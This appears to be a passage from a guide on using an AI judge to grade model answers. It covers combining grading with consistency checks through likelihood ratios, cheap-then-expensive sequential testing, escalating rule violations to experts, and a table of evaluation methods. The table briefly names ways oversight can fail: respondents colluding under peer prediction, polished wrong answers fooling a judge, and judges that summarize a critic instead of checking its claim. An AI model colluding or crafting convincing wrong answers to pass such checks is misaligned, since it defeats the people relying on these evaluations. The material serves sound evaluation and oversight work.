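Suppose the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4. Suppose also that 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass the consistency check, a ratio of 3. If the two tests are independent, 42% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones should pass both, and multiplying the ratios gives 4.2, which raises an even chance of being right to 81%. But if the sample shows 42% and 14%, the ratio is 0.42/0.14 = 3, the same as for the check alone. The grade then adds nothing once an answer has passed the check, because the wrong answers that pass are unusually convincing. The judge should use the measured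 ratio of 3, which gives 75%.

The same caution applies to agreement between two different models, since they often share errors.

Running the tests in sequence saves money. If a cheap check flags 10% of answers and only those get a more expensive test, the expensive test costs a tenth as much as running it on every answer. Some answers that pass the cheap check still contain errors, so the judge should also send a few of them, chosen at random, to the expensive test.

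### What to do with a violation

The judge should first confirm that the violation isn't a false alarm. If the rule does apply, the judge should flag both outputs, because choosing the more plausible one requires the judgment that the check was meant to avoid.

A third question can partly settle which output is wrong. In the earlier example of a yes/no question and its opposite, each answered correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, two inconsistent answers each had a 50% chance of being right. If a third, equally reliable and independent answer supports one of them, that one has an 80% chance of being right, the same as a single answer with no check. A consistent pair is right 94% of the time, and the supported answer reaches that level only if a fourth such answer also agrees with it. As before, the extra answers should come from a different method or different evidence.

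If the conflict remains, or a mistake would be serious, the case should go to an expert with both outputs and the rule they break, so that the expert has a specific conflict to resolve. The judge should also record violations, because repeated failures of one rule may reveal a fault in the system even when the original answers were right.

### Which method to try

| Situation | Method to try first | What to test or watch for |
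|---|---|---|
| The judge can usually answer the questions, or has a reliable reference answer | Direct grading | How often the judge accepts wrong answers |
| The judge can't answer them, but answers are short and easy to match | A second answer from a different model or method | How often wrong answers repeat |
| Strict rules link the answers, as with forecasts | Rule-based checks, including conditional probabilities | Whether consistent systems are more accurate on questions with known outcomes |
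| Ranking many models with a judge that knows little | Pairwise comparison on a sample of the pairs | Whether grading ranks them as well for less |
| Choosing between two open-ended answers | Pairwise comparison in both orders | Polish that hides a worse answer; if likely, comment on each answer separately first |
| The model keeps giving the same wrong answers | Different evidence, or an expert | Second models that share the error |
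| One respondent may be lying and most are honest | Peer prediction, with an observer chosen on questions with known answers | Collusion, and observers that reward wrong answers |
| A strong critic is available and the judge can test small claims | A critic's objection, which the judge checks | Judges that summarize the critic instead of checking |
| Several graders but no labels | Counting their disagreements | Agreement, which guarantees nothing |
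| A missed error would be very expensive | Expert review, including some answers that passed | Whether experts can find the errors |
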